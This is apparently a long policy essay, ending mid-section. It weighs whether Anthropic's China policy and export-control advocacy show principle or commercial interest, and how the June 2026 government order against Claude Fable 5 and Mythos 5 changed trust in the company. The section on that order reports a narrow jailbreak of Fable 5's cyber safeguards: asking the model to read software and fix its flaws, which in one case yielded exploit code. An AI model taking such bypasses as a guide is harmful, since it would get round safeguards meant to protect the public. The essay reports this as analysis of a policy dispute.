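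"Principle" here means only that the firm believes its position is right. A chief executive who wanted American supremacy for its own sake would count as principled, even if the company had abandoned its original mission. The method can therefore distinguish sincere belief from commercial interest, but it can't show whether the belief is still about safety.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how groups with moral and commercial motives come to support the same rule, using the example of laws that close liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. Politicians can then use the Baptists' moral argument to defend in public a law that also benefits the bootleggers.

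Bootleggers profit from laws that ban Sunday alcohol sales, but that doesn't make the laws bad. The details of a rule, though, can show who influenced it. When Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1977, environmental groups wanted less sulphur in the air, and power companies could often have achieved that by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. The new rules in effect made new power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, whatever coal they burned. This wasn't necessary for clean air, but it protected the eastern mines, whose coal was high in sulphur.

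An AI developer can be the Baptist and the bootlegger at once. Amodei warns about authoritarian AI and also runs a company that competes with Chinese laboratories, so asking who benefits from his proposals gets nowhere. Five other questions are more useful:

1. Costs borne: did the firm give up money, allies or access that it could foresee losing, without gaining something of similar value?
2. Consistency over time: did it keep its position when governments or its own finances changed?
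3. Consistency when the rule binds the firm: does it accept for itself what it asks of others?
4. Width of the request: does it ask for more than its stated reason needs, and would it profit from the extra?
5. Comparison with similar firms: do companies with the same commercial interest act the same way? If they do, interest is enough to explain the act.

### What Anthropic stands to gain and lose

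Chinese models are cheap, and Anthropic regards them as a threat to its business. In the October 2026 prospectus for its initial public offering, it told investors that companies which distil its models could launch products at lower cost and make Claude less distinctive (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*). It also warned that strict Western regulation might let competitors in less regulated countries move faster. Keeping chips from Chinese laboratories would ease both concerns.

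The controls may also help Anthropic get chips. It has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power and will need more, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). American buyers don't have to outbid Chinese ones for a chip that Nvidia is barred from selling in China. Because Anthropic doesn't serve China, it loses no customers there to the controls.

The danger from copying may be smaller than the prospectus suggests. After Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of copying Claude, Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook told Fortune (2026) that such copying could even prove Claude's value as the original, and that investors need not worry much about its effect on profits.

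Supporting chip export controls also risks offending companies that Anthropic depends on. Nvidia, which fought the controls for years, makes many of the chips that Claude runs on and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. A quarrel with Nvidia would be expensive, but Anthropic could survive it because it also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon.

Investors have less leverage over Anthropic than they might seem to. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion, out of $141 billion raised. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the directors, and the business partners that have invested hold mainly non-voting shares. Unhappy investors could refuse to put in more money, but they could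 not vote to change Anthropic's China policy, so the founders can't easily blame shareholders for a commercial decision.

Officials can do more damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reported that Anthropic told investors its public positions might bring investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic also said it expected to keep speaking out and backing political groups. When the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the valuations of both Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their best models. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) found that the order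 barely moved its central valuation forecast of about $1.1 trillion, though it made very bad outcomes more likely until Commerce lifted it.

### How Anthropic's record fares

| Act | Costs borne | Over time | When it binds Anthropic | Width | Similar firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting chip controls | Angered a supplier and officials | Steady since January 2025 | Mainly binds others | Export promotion goes beyond the safety reason | Most have not campaigned for them |
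| Barring Chinese-owned customers | Real but small | Extended an older ban | Binds only Anthropic | Wide, at Anthropic's own expense | None had done so by autumn 2025 |
| Seeking a law against distillation | Almost none | A request since 2026 | Costs it little | Depends on the wording | OpenAI has the same complaint |
| Leaving the trade association | Small | Fits its earlier position | Not tested | Not tested | Google and OpenAI were still members |
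| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Large and foreseeable | Kept two limits after dropping others | Binds only Anthropic | Narrow | OpenAI and Google accepted looser terms |
| Seeking Gulf investment | None, since it brings in money | Reversed an earlier practice | Relaxed its own standard | Not tested | OpenAI also worked with Gulf investors |

Anthropic's support for chip controls is some evidence of principle, even though the company benefits from them commercially. Every American developer gains if Chinese developers run short of chips, so a purely commercial firm has a reason to stay quiet and let others lobby. OpenAI and Google would profit as much as Anthropic from weaker Chinese competitors, and could leave Anthropic to do the lobbying and annoy Nvidia and the White House. Anthropic kept lobbying for the controls even after the administration had overruled it on two generations of Nvidia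 chips.

The comparison is imperfect because the three companies' interests differ. Google sells cloud computing and its own AI chips to foreign customers, and OpenAI plans data centres abroad, so both could suffer if foreign buyers came to distrust American hardware. Anthropic sells models and has less to lose from such distrust. Principle still explains its support for the controls better than it would explain theirs, though not by much.

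Anthropic's exit from the Information Technology Industry Council is a little more evidence of principle. The council had supported Anthropic in its lawsuit over the Pentagon's supply-chain label, and Anthropic left while an appeals court was still deciding the case. A company thinking only of its own interests might have waited a few weeks. But the council had already given its support in court, and Curi's report of the exit presented Anthropic as breaking with its industry over national security, which is useful publicity.

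An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that barring majority-Chinese-owned companies would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The executive also accepted that competitors would get some of the business, and the ban extended to customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud services, The Decoder reported.

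The sum is modest for Anthropic. A loss of $200 million to $300 million a year would have been about 3% or 4% of revenue that autumn, when sales were running at about $7 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, so it now earns the amount of that annual loss in less than two days. But the ban continues, and the business it gives up has probably grown too. If Chinese-owned companies would still have provided 3% of revenue, the ban would now cost about $500 million a quarter.

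Anthropic loses revenue by barring Chinese-owned companies, but part of the ban also protects it from competitors. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were among the companies likely to be affected, and they all build competing models, so a commercial firm might well refuse to sell to them. It would have less reason to refuse a Chinese-owned shop or games studio that had no plans to build a model, but Anthropic barred those too. The ban may be broader than its military justification requires, but barring these extra customers costs Anthropic money, so the breadth looks more like caution than self-interest.

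A law against distillation attacks would protect Anthropic's most valuable asset and have the government pay for enforcement. A firm acting on principle and one acting for profit would both want such a law, so supporting it is weak evidence of either motive.

The wording of the law Anthropic supports would be better evidence of its motives. A ban on fraudulent access by companies in adversary countries would address most of its stated worries. A ban on anyone training a model on another's outputs against the developer's terms would also protect Anthropic from American start-ups and universities. If Anthropic pushed for the second ban, that would suggest commercial interest was the stronger motive.

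The Pentagon refusal is the strongest evidence of principle, because Anthropic knew roughly what it might lose. It put at risk an agreement worth up to $200 million, and the defence secretary had threatened it with the supply-chain label before it refused. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

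According to Semafor, most of Anthropic's fights with the White House, including this one, have also improved its reputation with the engineers it wants to hire, which matters in an industry short of talent. But this benefit was hard to predict in February, when Anthropic faced a threat with a deadline. OpenAI and Google faced a similar choice and accepted looser terms.

The dispute also involved rivalry. In a leaked memo written at the time, Amodei called Sam Altman's public statements "straight up lies". Fortune (2026) reported that he later apologised for the tone and said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views". Altman then said, apparently about Anthropic, that it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms. Dislike of a competitor does not rule out sincere concern about surveillance.

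The refusal is weaker evidence that principle drives Anthropic's China policy. Anthropic gave up the contract over surveillance of Americans and the reliability of autonomous weapons, while its argument for a democratic lead was a reason to keep the contract and supply the military. The refusal showed that Anthropic will risk money for some principles, but not that the wish to hold China back is one of them.

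**Gulf investment.** In July 2025 Amodei told staff in a leaked Slack message that Anthropic would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators", according to WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted this with his 2024 essay, which argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

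Anthropic had also changed its practice. It had earlier turned down Saudi money, according to CNBC and The American Bazaar. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," Amodei told staff. When Anthropic announced a funding round that September, it named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among the investors. It barred Chinese-owned customers the same month.

Amodei could reply that an investor without control gets only a share of the profits, whereas a country with chips or model weights gets the technology itself, which is the main concern of his argument about democracies. The distinction is reasonable, but he acknowledged in the message that investors who might join later rounds could gain some soft power over the company. He was also willing to accept an obvious compromise of his principle once the money was large enough and competitors were raising it. OpenAI's Stargate data-centre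 project, for example, already had a state-backed Emirati investor.

The Gulf decision counts against Anthropic, but it doesn't prove that profit came first, because a firm that believed it had to stay at the frontier to make AI safe might have made the same choice. Suppose someone starts with even odds between principle and commercial interest. If they give the Pentagon refusal an illustrative likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of principle and the Gulf decision a ratio of 1/3, they end up back at even odds.

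**Controls on Anthropic's own models.** Amodei's essay of 11 June 2026 proposed letting the government block models that pose unacceptable risks. The next day Commerce issued its order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concerns that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities the model could find were minor, and that competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Fortune (2026) reported that dozens of security executives agreed this ability was normal for a model built to write secure code. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic added a new safety classifier.

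A company can want safety rules and still object to a badly made decision. The order did not follow the independent testing procedure that Amodei had proposed. But any regulated company would point out that its competitors' products have the same flaw, so Anthropic's reply is weak evidence of its motive. A better test would be how Anthropic responds to a decision that follows his procedure and still goes against the company.

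Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its measures for complying with export rules had not always worked and that it had itself reported some breaches to the government. This is mildly to its credit, but companies have a commercial reason to report their own breaches, since regulators usually treat them more leniently when they do.

Slowing down would cost Anthropic the most. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company would take that position if it were protecting its sales, or if it had concluded, as Gan's model suggests, that a laboratory slowing down alone loses most of the benefit.

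### Nvidia and OpenAI

Nvidia's record is easier to explain, because it fits a commercial motive both in what its positions cost the company and in how they changed over time. Nvidia opposed chip controls while China was a large market and softened its opposition once it had little business left to lose there. Its position on smuggling changed over the same period.

Nvidia's commercial interest in selling chips to China doesn't refute its argument that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Kelly Sloan, a conservative columnist, made the same case in the Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy* (2026). Sloan wanted the US to flood China with chips better than Chinese ones but worse than the best American ones. Neither Nvidia's motives nor Anthropic's can settle which side of the policy dispute is right.

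OpenAI has cited competition with China less consistently than Anthropic has. It stressed the rivalry to the Trump administration in 2025 but left it out of its public policy agenda a year later. Among other requests, it used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules, which would save it money whether or not China was close behind. OpenAI also belonged to the trade association that opposed the chip bills. The Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract hours after excluding Anthropic.

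The contract contained limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI worked to strengthen them after criticism. But almost none of its positions on China have required it to give anything up. A commercial motive is enough to explain these positions, though OpenAI's leaders may also believe in them. This judgement covers only its geopolitical campaigning, and the same tests might give a different result for its safety research.

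### The charge of regulatory capture

Yao and Guo, the Fudan University scholars who criticised Amodei's position on autonomous weapons, also offer the most careful commercial interpretation of his June essay. They argue that Anthropic's warnings show investors how well it manages risk, which helps turn its reputation for safety into an asset the market can price. Anthropic already spends heavily on testing its models, so its costs would hardly change if the law required every developer of powerful models to do the same. But start-ups, universities and open-source developers would face a new barrier.

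Yao and Guo don't regard this as proof of bad faith and write that safety claims and commercial interests can reinforce each other. American conservatives are blunter. Sloan attributed Amodei's calls for regulation to "rent-seeking", or trying to profit from rules instead of better products, and compared him to a New York taxi driver keeping newcomers out. Jon Decker, who runs the conservative group American Commitment, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (2026) that Anthropic was pursuing "its own regulatory capture scheme".

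Amodei had answered the charge for Anthropic in a statement in autumn 2025. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols but exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic supported that exemption and had proposed an early version of it. Amodei added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also said that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies, and that it had given up significant revenue to do so.

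As far as start-ups are concerned, the exemption is a good answer to the charge that the aim is to keep newcomers out. Amodei's later proposal for mandatory testing would apply only above a threshold of computing power, so it would also spare most universities and small companies. Yao and Guo overlook how much this weakens their case.

The capture argument is stronger for two other groups. A well-funded newcomer trying to reach the frontier would cross the threshold before it had much revenue. A developer of open-weight models might fail a test that a closed model could pass, because users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. These competitors are the most likely to force Anthropic's prices down.

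The behaviour of other companies counts against the theory that Anthropic supports safety legislation to keep out newcomers. OpenAI and Google also have large testing programmes and would benefit from such a barrier, yet Curi notes that Anthropic has split from both over the legislation. Either OpenAI and Google see less commercial value in such rules than the critics do, or they expect the rules to cost them more than the barrier is worth.

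Decker overstates his evidence when he accuses Anthropic of trying to shut Americans out of Chinese AI. Ten days later, in his reply to the open-weight letter, Amodei denied ever having sought such a ban. Decker also thinks the June order shows that Anthropic's advocacy backfired. Yao and Guo similarly argue that moving closer to Washington's security agenda did not protect the company and forced it to disable its models for every customer. Both accounts are right that Anthropic suffered a loss. But it did not choose or clearly foresee that loss, so the loss can't count as a sacrifice for principle. It also doesn't show that the original motive was innocent, since a self-interested plan can fail too.

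### The charge from people who share its fears

Some people in the effective altruism movement, where many of Anthropic's early supporters came from, consider the company untrustworthy. They argue that its leaders let early investors believe it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account did push the frontier. These critics also accuse the company of quietly dropping safety commitments, and of working to weaken safety bills while appearing to support them. In effect, they ask Anthropic's employees to compare how likely this record would be if the leadership cared more about beating China than about preventing human extinction with how likely it would be if the leadership did not.

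The best argument from Anthropic's critics is that its changes of mind have repeatedly made it more like an ordinary competitor. A company that was simply learning, they argue, would sometimes become stricter and sometimes looser.

Part of the case rests on anonymous sources, and some employees dispute the central promise, saying that holding back from the frontier was a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment. Even if they are right, Anthropic left at least one major backer with a false impression about something important. The argument about the direction of Anthropic's changes also depends on counting all of them, and the company has since moved the other way on several points. In 2026 it asked for mandatory testing, having earlier favoured rules limited to transparency, and agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

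Conservatives infer a commercial motive from Anthropic's requests for regulation, while these critics infer one from its resistance to regulation. If both count as evidence of self-interest, no behaviour could count against it. Proponents of the theory need to specify which rules a self-interested Anthropic would support. The most plausible version is that it would back light rules it already meets and resist heavier ones that could delay its products. That fits its support for SB 53 and its objections to the stricter SB 1047 fairly well, but it fits less well with Amodei's request for a law that would let the government stop the release of Anthropic's own models.

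## How the advocacy changed trust in the organisations

On 11 June 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would let the government stop the release of dangerous models. The next day the Commerce Department stopped two of Anthropic's models, although no such law was in place. Critics said the company had caused this by telling Washington for years that AI was a threat to national security. If they are right, the advocacy has lost Anthropic the trust of the government it was trying to persuade.

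### The June restriction

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to stop people using it to attack computers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing.

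On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own staff, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out Lutnick's two legal grounds:

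- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Lutnick stretched the regulation by applying it to all foreigners, though it concerns particular countries. He also applied it to a model that customers never receive, because it stays on servers and they only send it questions. Commerce had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the law. Anthropic had itself complained in *2028* that the chip rules have the same gap. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce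 Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, judged that the government's authority was still unsettled two weeks later.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no evidence for this, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg report, notes that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported another reason from an official, who said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. According to Semafor, the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that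 nobody had raised this in the talks about Fable 5.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of one jailbreak technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks like this from universal ones, which would open up a wide range of forbidden abilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of testing that involved the American and British governments. Anthropic thought that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over narrow ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a fair and transparent process set out in law.

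On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported the terms. Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocks the behaviour Amazon found and sends the blocked requests to another model, Opus 4.8. It had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments.

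### Whether Anthropic brought it on itself

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Amodei of "ridiculous fearmongering" and said he was now "reaping what he sowed". A word count by the Financial Times seemed to support him. The newspaper analysed official statements, social media posts and articles that Anthropic and Amodei had published in 2026, and compared them with those of OpenAI and Sam Altman. Digital Today relayed the results:

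| | Anthropic and Amodei | OpenAI and Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Terms related to risk, regulation and safety, per 1,000 words | 5 | 0.6 |
| Uses of "risk" | 336 | 30 |
| Uses of "safeguard" | 121 | 33 |
| Uses of "vulnerability" | 128 | 10 |

Anthropic talks about danger far more than OpenAI does, but a word count includes reassurances as well as warnings. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic used "safeguard" or "safeguards" seven times, mostly to argue that Fable 5 was safe enough to sell. "Vulnerability" is also the ordinary term for a software security flaw, so a company whose newest model finds such flaws will use the word often.

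Even a perfect count could not show that the warnings caused the order. Anthropic had been issuing them for years, so they do not explain why the government acted on that Friday. The comparison with OpenAI also supports LeCun less than it first seemed to. OpenAI used such words about an eighth as often as Anthropic, yet two weeks after the order it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

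A more careful version of the charge is that Anthropic's warnings made it harder for the company to refuse the government's requests. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that he had refused. Sacks considered this inconsistent with the company's lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a Washington policy expert called the export-control order "government messaging 101". On this view, any company that leads discussion of AI safety and then seems reluctant to deal with a safety problem can expect tough treatment.

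The two sides disagree about how reluctant Anthropic was. Officials told Fox Business that the company brushed off their concerns and claimed Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat, that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that officials wanted the model down within 90 minutes but gave no details. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that a White House official told Politico the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours". In both accounts, the government asked for a withdrawal and Anthropic kept the model running while it argued. Anthropic had some reason to feel wronged, because a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

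The security flaw best explains the timing of the order, which came shortly after Amazon's report. Commerce lifted it after Anthropic fixed the problem. Fox Business reported that five other companies had also found a workaround. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which is more serious than its first statement suggested.

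It is much less clear that the flaw justified the response. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the reaction seemed "way out of line" with the researchers' findings (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the same technique worked on GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. But S&P Global (2026) reported that he also confirmed no other department had conducted a review. If Amazon first raised the matter on the Thursday, as the ChinaTalk podcast host Jordan Schneider understood, the evaluation took about a day.

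Others think the government was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. EFF, a digital rights group that backed Anthropic in court, describes the order as the next stage of a war on one company. (It mistakenly calls Lutnick's letter an executive order.) Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran Project Maven, said it "smacks of an ongoing vendetta". The day after the order, Hegseth posted that he had thrown Anthropic out of the Pentagon "forever" and that every passing day proved him right. His post shows he welcomed the order, but not that he was involved in it.

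Shanahan also thought Anthropic and the Pentagon had been moving towards a reconciliation (Breaking Defense, *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon*, 2026). Sacks denied any connection with earlier disputes. An administration seeking revenge would probably not have relented after 18 days or asked OpenAI to hold back as well. Still, Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, saw "deep personal animosity" between the government and the company, and wondered whether OpenAI or Google would have received the same treatment (Schneider, *Emergency Pod*, 2026).

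The flaw probably prompted officials to act, while bad relations and the argument over withdrawal probably turned what might have been a request into an order. Anthropic's warnings helped officials justify the order, but the government did not need them. It did not need Anthropic's lobbying for export controls either, since Lutnick relied on a 2018 law and an existing regulation. But because Anthropic had once asked for export limits on some model weights, it could not easily argue that export law should not cover models.

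### The administration and Congress

Trust in a developer can mean believing that it tells the truth, that it will keep supplying what it sells, or that its advice serves someone besides itself. Statements, votes and signatures give some evidence about each kind of trust, but they come from the most engaged people in any group and, unlike a survey, do not measure how common an opinion is.

The Trump administration was divided about Anthropic before June. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company, but other officials still wanted its models, and the president had said its people were very smart. A presidential memorandum issued shortly before the order reflected this division. Without naming Anthropic, it directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies they considered uncooperative, but allowed the agencies to apply for waivers if national security required it.

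After the order, a senior official told Fox Business that dealing with Anthropic had created a lack of trust. The settlement of 30 June brought the company and the government closer, because Anthropic gave selected government partners expanded early access to its models. But in early September Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the contract talks, repeated that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Lutnick's comments the day before had pointed the other way, and Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, took this as a sign that the administration was not aligned.

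These officials complain that Anthropic refuses requests. It rejected the Pentagon's terms in February and refused to take Fable 5 down when asked in June. Its campaign against chip sales to China also annoyed the White House, but nobody in the administration cited it as a reason for the order. Officials who distrust the company keep using its models, which suggests that their distrust is more about whether it will comply with requests than about its competence.

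Anthropic has gained influence in Congress. It lost its arguments with the administration over chips in 2025, but in 2026 bills on chips and distillation that matched its requests won support from both parties. The committee votes are the best available measure of support for Anthropic's positions, but they are poor evidence of trust in the company, because a legislator who already wanted to restrict China can vote for a chip ban without believing anything Anthropic says about safety.

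The July hearing is a little more informative. Ami Bera, a Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation with the government. Other members defended fair procedure more than the company. Pramila Jayapal worried about ad hoc enforcement, and Gregory Meeks objected to making policy through private letters to individual firms. Kessler told Bera that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review process. Future cooperation from AI developers will therefore be hard to interpret, since it may reflect fear of another such letter as much as trust in the government.

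### The industry and its customers

Before the order, competitors had treated Anthropic's warnings as marketing. In April, Altman mocked the launch of Mythos, comparing it to announcing that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on people. Cybersecurity professionals were more sympathetic when the government acted. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The signers included people at Nvidia, the company that had fought Anthropic hardest over chip exports.

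While supporting Anthropic, the signatories wrote that its models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that security teams used several others every day. Anthropic had held an earlier version of Mythos back from wide release because of its hacking ability, and now its best defence was that what Fable 5 had done was ordinary. The two claims are compatible, because the first concerned a model without Fable 5's safeguards and the second concerned one narrow way round them. But people who heard both might understandably trust the next warning less. EFF, despite taking Anthropic's side, wrote that the company had contributed to public anxiety about Mythos.

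Anthropic continued to cooperate with other companies on technical work. After the order, it began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for ranking how serious a jailbreak is, even though Amazon's findings had led to the shutdown. Later that summer, Anthropic was isolated on policy over open-weight models and chip exports, but this does not seem to have stopped engineers from working together.

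Customers also worried about losing access to the models. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote in a research note that Axios quoted. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, thought the risk applied equally to future models from OpenAI and Google. He saw a big advantage for open models, which nobody can withdraw. Many of the best open models are Chinese.

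Some politicians in allied countries reacted the same way. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were trying out. Both already had reasons to want more national control over technology, and the European Commission had proposed a technological sovereignty package before the order, so the episode strengthened an existing movement.

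Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said export controls were "very poorly suited" to the government's aim because allies were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence at that moment (Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026)). The government caused most of the damage to trust in the US as a supplier, but the damage is awkward for Anthropic because its proposed coalition of democracies and export drive both depend on that trust.

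In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, recalls that strict controls on night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption similarly pushed buyers towards other suppliers and encouraged other countries to develop their own technology. He thinks weak controls also fail, because goods leak to China and Russia, and he sees no clearly better choice. His argument applies both to the chip controls Anthropic wants and to the order imposed on it.

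### Chinese officials and researchers

Chinese observers had little trust in Anthropic to lose. It had barred Chinese-owned customers, and Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* surveyed Chinese official, semi-official and social media coverage of the Pentagon dispute and found a good deal of gloating about Anthropic. One outlet noted that a leading promoter of the "China AI threat narrative" now faced restrictions itself on national security grounds.

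Several Chinese commentators argued that American AI companies stress national security to show how important they are, and that this strengthens the state's claim to control what they make. Washington has long warned that Beijing can force Chinese companies to hand over data and technology, and the commentators asked why anyone should trust American AI if the US government can likewise compel access to it. The Atlantic Council points out that it suits Beijing to portray American governance as chaotic, but accepts that the contradiction in the American position is real.

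The argument about security language resembles the claim that Anthropic brought the June order on itself, but it is more convincing when applied to the Pentagon dispute. Amodei had argued that democracies need military superiority in AI. A defence secretary who agreed could reasonably ask why a supplier should decide how the military uses it.

The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily responded directly to *2028*. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published two days before the order, its staff reporters wrote that advising Washington on how to contain China was "clearly outside its lane" for a technology company. They accused Anthropic of trying to weaken competitors, win sales abroad, and make itself look better by belittling Chinese laboratories. As evidence, they cited job advertisements for geopolitical analysts with salaries of up to $295,000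 and a price comparison. In that comparison, generating 50 million tokens (the small units of text that models produce) with Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as with OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's.

The price gap gives Anthropic a reason to fear Chinese competition, but that alone is little evidence of its motive. The reporters also did not answer the distillation charge. They put "distillation" in quotation marks and treated the accusation as a way of casting doubt on Chinese companies, without discussing the accounts and prompts that Anthropic had described. The Chinese officials who reportedly defended distillation in July disputed that the practice is wrong, which does not settle whether it happened.

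Chinese opinion of Anthropic varies. The two Fudan University scholars did not accuse the company of bad faith, and Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported the end of the June restriction without gloating. But suspicion of Anthropic matters because Amodei's plan for slowing AI development eventually needs China's agreement. China dismissed the September call for a slower pace, which several companies had backed, so Anthropic's record can't be the whole reason, though *2028* made Anthropic easier to suspect.

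### Independent scholars

Researchers outside the companies tend to side with Anthropic when the government puts pressure on it, and to doubt it when it writes about China. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations described Hegseth's February announcement as a "power play aimed at destroying the company". The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, and EFF, which campaigns for civil liberties, both criticised the June order. All three could object without accepting Anthropic's view of China.

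*2028* was received less favourably. Ding criticised the quality of its analysis, and people need to trust an organisation's analysis if they are to treat it as a source of expertise and not just as an interested party. McGuire, by contrast, thought the June episode supported Anthropic's position. He said the Biden administration had spent a year debating the Diffusion Rule alone, and that a country needs a long lead over China if it is to spend that long writing good rules. But McGuire already favoured the chip controls, so his agreement does not show that Anthropic has won over any doubters.

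As governments worry more about who uses a model and for what, they rely on developers to monitor customers and judge their intentions. Reddie, who directs a security research centre at Berkeley, is wary of this role because developers have strong commercial incentives that may conflict with public objectives. The concern applies to every developer, but particularly to Anthropic, which already decides whether to sell to customers based on their owners' nationality and asks people to trust its stated reasons.

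### The AI safety community

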